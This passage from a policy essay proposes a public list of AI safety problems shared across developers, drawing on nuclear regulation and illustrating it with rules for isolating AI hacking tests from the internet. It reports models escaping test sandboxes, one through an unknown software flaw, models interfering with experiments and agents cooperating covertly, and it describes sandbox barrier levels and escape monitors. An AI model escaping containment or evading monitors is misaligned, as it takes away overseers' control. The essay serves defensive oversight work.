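The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out these terms.

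By the group's own account, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year. A forum comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how it is enforced. Any member can warn the others, but the published terms don't make anyone responsible for fixing the problem.

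The UK's AISI can run the same test on several developers' models, as it did in July, which a company can't easily do. It can tell developers and the public about a shared weakness, but it isn't a regulator and can't order anyone to fix it. The American government has its own testing agency and a framework for evaluating advanced models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it covers problems that several models share.

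| Arrangement | Who can raise a shared problem | Who has to find the answer | Who can make developers act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The scientific panel, the AI Office, outsiders who suspect a breach | Mostly each developer | The AI Office, within the Act's rules |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public, after a serious incident | Nobody in particular | The state can penalise a failure to report |
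| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Nobody in particular | Nobody outside the group |
| UK AISI | Its own testers | Each developer | Nobody |
| White House accord | The six companies and their auditors | Each company, or their joint meetings | Each company's board |

The middle column is the weakest. The NRC at least assigned engineers to its most important shared issues, but most of these arrangements pass on a warning and leave each company to interpret it.

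### Proposals for filling the gaps

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every company the flaw affects. An outsider could then report a flaw just once. Sharing reports would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. It would also let people outside the industry raise a shared problem before it causes an incident. But each company would still decide separately how to respond.

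Others want independent investigators like those who examine air crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reports from legal liability and set up an independent body to investigate. *Beyond Training* adds that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and investigators apart because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

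Such a body could have compared the incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and noticed the contractor they had in common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes comparing incidents from reconstructing a single one, and calls the analysis of AI incidents still "nascent". Researchers have looked for patterns in public databases, but these can't include incidents that companies haven't disclosed.

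Investigators are good at connecting incidents, but they need an incident to investigate, so someone also has to ask about accidents that haven't happened. No American reactor vessel had split open when the committee wrote its letter in 1965, and no reactor had needed emergency cooling after a large pipe break when the AEC held its hearing.

A third group of proposals is about common standards. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls for shared safety standards, more transparency and international coordination. He headed safety at the American testing agency until 2026 and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that responses to AI incidents are "fragmented and sometimes improvised", and recommends standard procedures for developers, regulators and the companies that use the models.

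The Frontier Model Forum has started on one standard, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The draft is open for comments until 21 December, and the group advises against relying on it yet.

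The scale would let companies compare their problems, but none of its four scores counts how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. The NRC's formula for ranking issues did include the number of reactors affected. The jailbreak scale might also hide some shared weaknesses, because it gives a zero for added capability if other models or tools can already do the same thing. If every company's model had equally poor protection against some misuse, a jailbreak of any one model would add little, and each company could reasonably give it a low score.

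*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear regulation and lists lessons such as having a single oversight body, keeping technical expertise inside the regulator, using liability law, and investigating accidents and near misses. A public list of shared problems would add to these lessons by recording unsolved problems, whether or not they have caused an accident or near miss.

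### An illustration: keeping security tests off the internet

The scheme below is only an illustration. It applies methods from the reactor cases to one shared problem, keeping security tests isolated from the real internet.

A problem would have to meet something like the NRC's definition of an unresolved safety issue to get onto the list, and this one does. It affected tests of models from several developers, and AISI's own testing also reached a real target, as Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes. The existing rules are also inadequate. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, reviews the best-known security guides and finds almost nothing for scoring how well a given test environment (a "sandbox") contains an agent. He may have a commercial interest in the subject, but he names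 the guides, so readers can check his claim.

Each entry has to be narrow enough for someone to finish, which is why the committee split "multiple failures" into parts in 1977. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the summer's failures as one story. Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw. What a model does after it gets out is a separate problem that depends on the model. A list for AI would therefore have separate entries for accidental connections, breakouts and the model's behaviour. The first two are about how people build tests, so they can share a standard.

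Until that standard exists, a developer would have to take three precautions when testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off. Before the test, staff would try to reach an outside address from every test machine and check that no fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. During the test, someone outside the test environment would watch the run and be able to cut the connection.

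The first requirement would probably have caught Irregular's fault but not the flaw OpenAI's models used, so the third is necessary. In 1971 the AEC told engineers to assume that the early emergency water would miss the core. Testers should similarly assume that the model will get out.

A developer that couldn't meet the requirements could still run shorter tests, since Irregular's problem usually appeared after hundreds of steps. This would be like running a reactor at reduced power. Stopping all tests would be harder to justify, because developers would know less about how well their models can hack. Tests that need internet access, as AISI's July test did, could go ahead with live monitoring and a short list of sites the model may contact.

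**An owner and a deadline.** The Frontier Model Forum already has a way to share information, but a badly connected test machine doesn't clearly fit any of its three categories. The Forum also doesn't include Irregular, or Nvidia and SpaceX, which both signed the accord. A government official should therefore be responsible for the problem. That could be Michael while the task force exists, and afterwards a named person at the American testing agency.

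The interim condition could start on 31 January 2027. The accord companies have promised minimum standards by then for controls meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The owner would have six more months to produce a final standard. If the owner missed that deadline, the interim condition would tighten to allow long hacking tests only on machines with no physical connection to the internet. This would be a little unfair to a company that had cooperated, but it would give every company a reason to help finish the work.

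**A form of resolution.** The standard would need a pass mark that an inspector could check. The TechRadar article describes a draft scoring system, still under review, that rates barriers from 0 to 4:

| Strength | What the barrier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The program inside can ignore it or go around it |
| 2 | The program can't bypass it, but the operator can change the settings |
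| 3 | The core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it is on |
| 4 | The isolation is part of the system's structure |

A pass mark of 2 would be too low. A level 2 barrier would stop many models from getting out, but people can still set it up wrongly, and the connection in Irregular's tests came from a misunderstanding between people. Level 3 would prevent changes after someone turns the barrier on, but not a mistake made before then. The standard would therefore require level 3 and keep the check for outside connections.

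The list would show three dates for each problem: when the owner published the standard, when each developer and contractor confirmed that it had complied, and when an outsider had checked. The owner wouldn't mark the problem as resolved just because the standard had been published. The ACRS did that for accident instruments, and Three Mile Island showed why it wasn't enough.

**Models already in use.** A new standard doesn't fix tests that have already been run. SC Media suggests that customers should be able to find out, months later, whether their runs passed through a faulty setup. For each run, the tester would record the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed. With such records, Anthropic could probably have narrowed its search before going through 481 million runs.

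A developer would then check whether it had relied partly on a faulty test when releasing any current model, and would repeat the tests that mattered. If the results were worse, it could restrict a model that runs on its own computers. It couldn't do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users would already have copies. This is a harder problem than changing old reactors, which was expensive, because changing every copy of an open-weight model is close to impossible.

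**An outside check.** The accord companies' auditors could all use the same check, in which they put a harmless server outside the test environment and try to reach it from inside. One check of a contractor such as Irregular would serve all its customers, much as one review of Midland's cooling design could have served Oconee and Rancho Seco. AISI has the skills to help design the check, but someone else should inspect AISI's own tests.

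When the owner closed the problem, the list would record the assumptions behind the decision and the events that would contradict them. Any of those events would be a reason to reopen the problem.

| Assumption | Event that reopens the problem |
|---|---|
| Test machines can't reach outside addresses | Any unplanned connection, at any developer or contractor |
| Models can't break through the barrier | An escape, or a new model much better at hacking than those used to test the barrier |
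| Monitors notice an escape and stop it | An escape that a monitor missed or misread |

Any of these events would start a two-week review covering every developer, and the interim condition would apply again until the review ended. New models belong in the table because a barrier that contained a weaker model may not contain a stronger one. Reactor manufacturers created a similar problem when they enlarged cores without enlarging the containments in proportion.

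This scheme would have helped in July 2026, when Irregular's warning could have become one public entry instead of a series of company announcements over seven weeks. It would have helped less with the January incident, which nobody could have listed until Anthropic discovered it in August. For that incident, the connection check before each run would have helped more than everything else in the scheme.

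### Objections to the comparison with reactors

Reactor issues took years to settle, while developers replace their models in months. The AEC took 30 months to get from its interim criteria for emergency cooling to the final rule, and a company that released a model every three months would release ten in that time. But many shared problems involve things that outlast a model, such as a contractor's test environment, a benchmark, or the practice of reading a model's reasoning. Interim conditions can also come quickly. The AEC issued its interim criteria about six months after the last of the 1970 semiscale tests. Tracking shared problems separately from single models can therefore work well for test isolation, but it works less well for a weakness caused by one training method, which developers may abandon before anyone finishes studying it.

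Most AI developers also have no licence that a regulator could attach a condition to. The EU can use the AI Act instead, and governments and large companies can put conditions in their contracts to buy AI services. A few contractors test models for many developers, so a condition on those contractors would reach much of the industry. None of these options convincingly deals with an American developer that refuses. According to the White House's statement, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models also interfered with experiments in the summer study, haven't signed the accord. For such companies, the interim condition in the illustration would only be advice.

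Companies may be afraid to tell competitors about their failures. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Antitrust law also limits what rivals can agree on. The Forum's own agreement best answers these concerns, because it keeps shared information confidential, restricts how members use it, and has lawyers check for compliance with antitrust law. Warning a competitor about a flaw is also easier to defend than agreeing with that competitor to delay a product. If a shared problem calls for limits on what companies may test or release, the government should set them.

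The forum also recommends that sharing information shouldn't trigger a duty to report it to the government. It would leave less serious incidents and near misses mainly to voluntary sharing, because a very broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Both points are reasonable, but near misses are often the first sign of a shared problem. The rods that stuck at Browns Ferry did no damage, but they helped bring about the rule on failed scrams. A fair compromise would protect the companies' candid analysis but require a short notice that an incident had happened.

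A public list might help attackers. This risk is greater for AI than it was for reactors, because anyone can try a published jailbreak, whereas reading the committee's letter about a pressure vessel didn't give anyone the means to break it. The list could name each problem, its owner and its deadline without explaining how to exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum plans something similar for material that is too sensitive to publish. An entry on test isolation would reveal very little to attackers.

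There is no good way to publicly list a jailbreak that works on every model and that nobody can fix, because even a general description might help attackers find it. The owner would have to keep the entry secret for a while, and the public would have to trust that someone was working on the problem. Setting a fixed date for publishing the entry, and briefly explaining any extension to the public, would at least make it harder to hide a problem merely because it was embarrassing.

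A list of shared problems can also make delay seem acceptable. Critics accused the NRC of using the word "generic" to do this. A developer could similarly answer a hard question about its new model by saying that the problem is on the list.

The best protection is an interim condition that imposes a continuing loss on the developer until someone solves the problem. The 1971 limits on reactor power worked this way. Deadlines alone are weaker. PWR owners, for example, were still working on their pump screens more than twenty years after the NRC opened the issue. If nobody can enforce the interim condition, it fails too. The public could still see from the list how long each problem had been open, but the list would give developers little reason to hurry.
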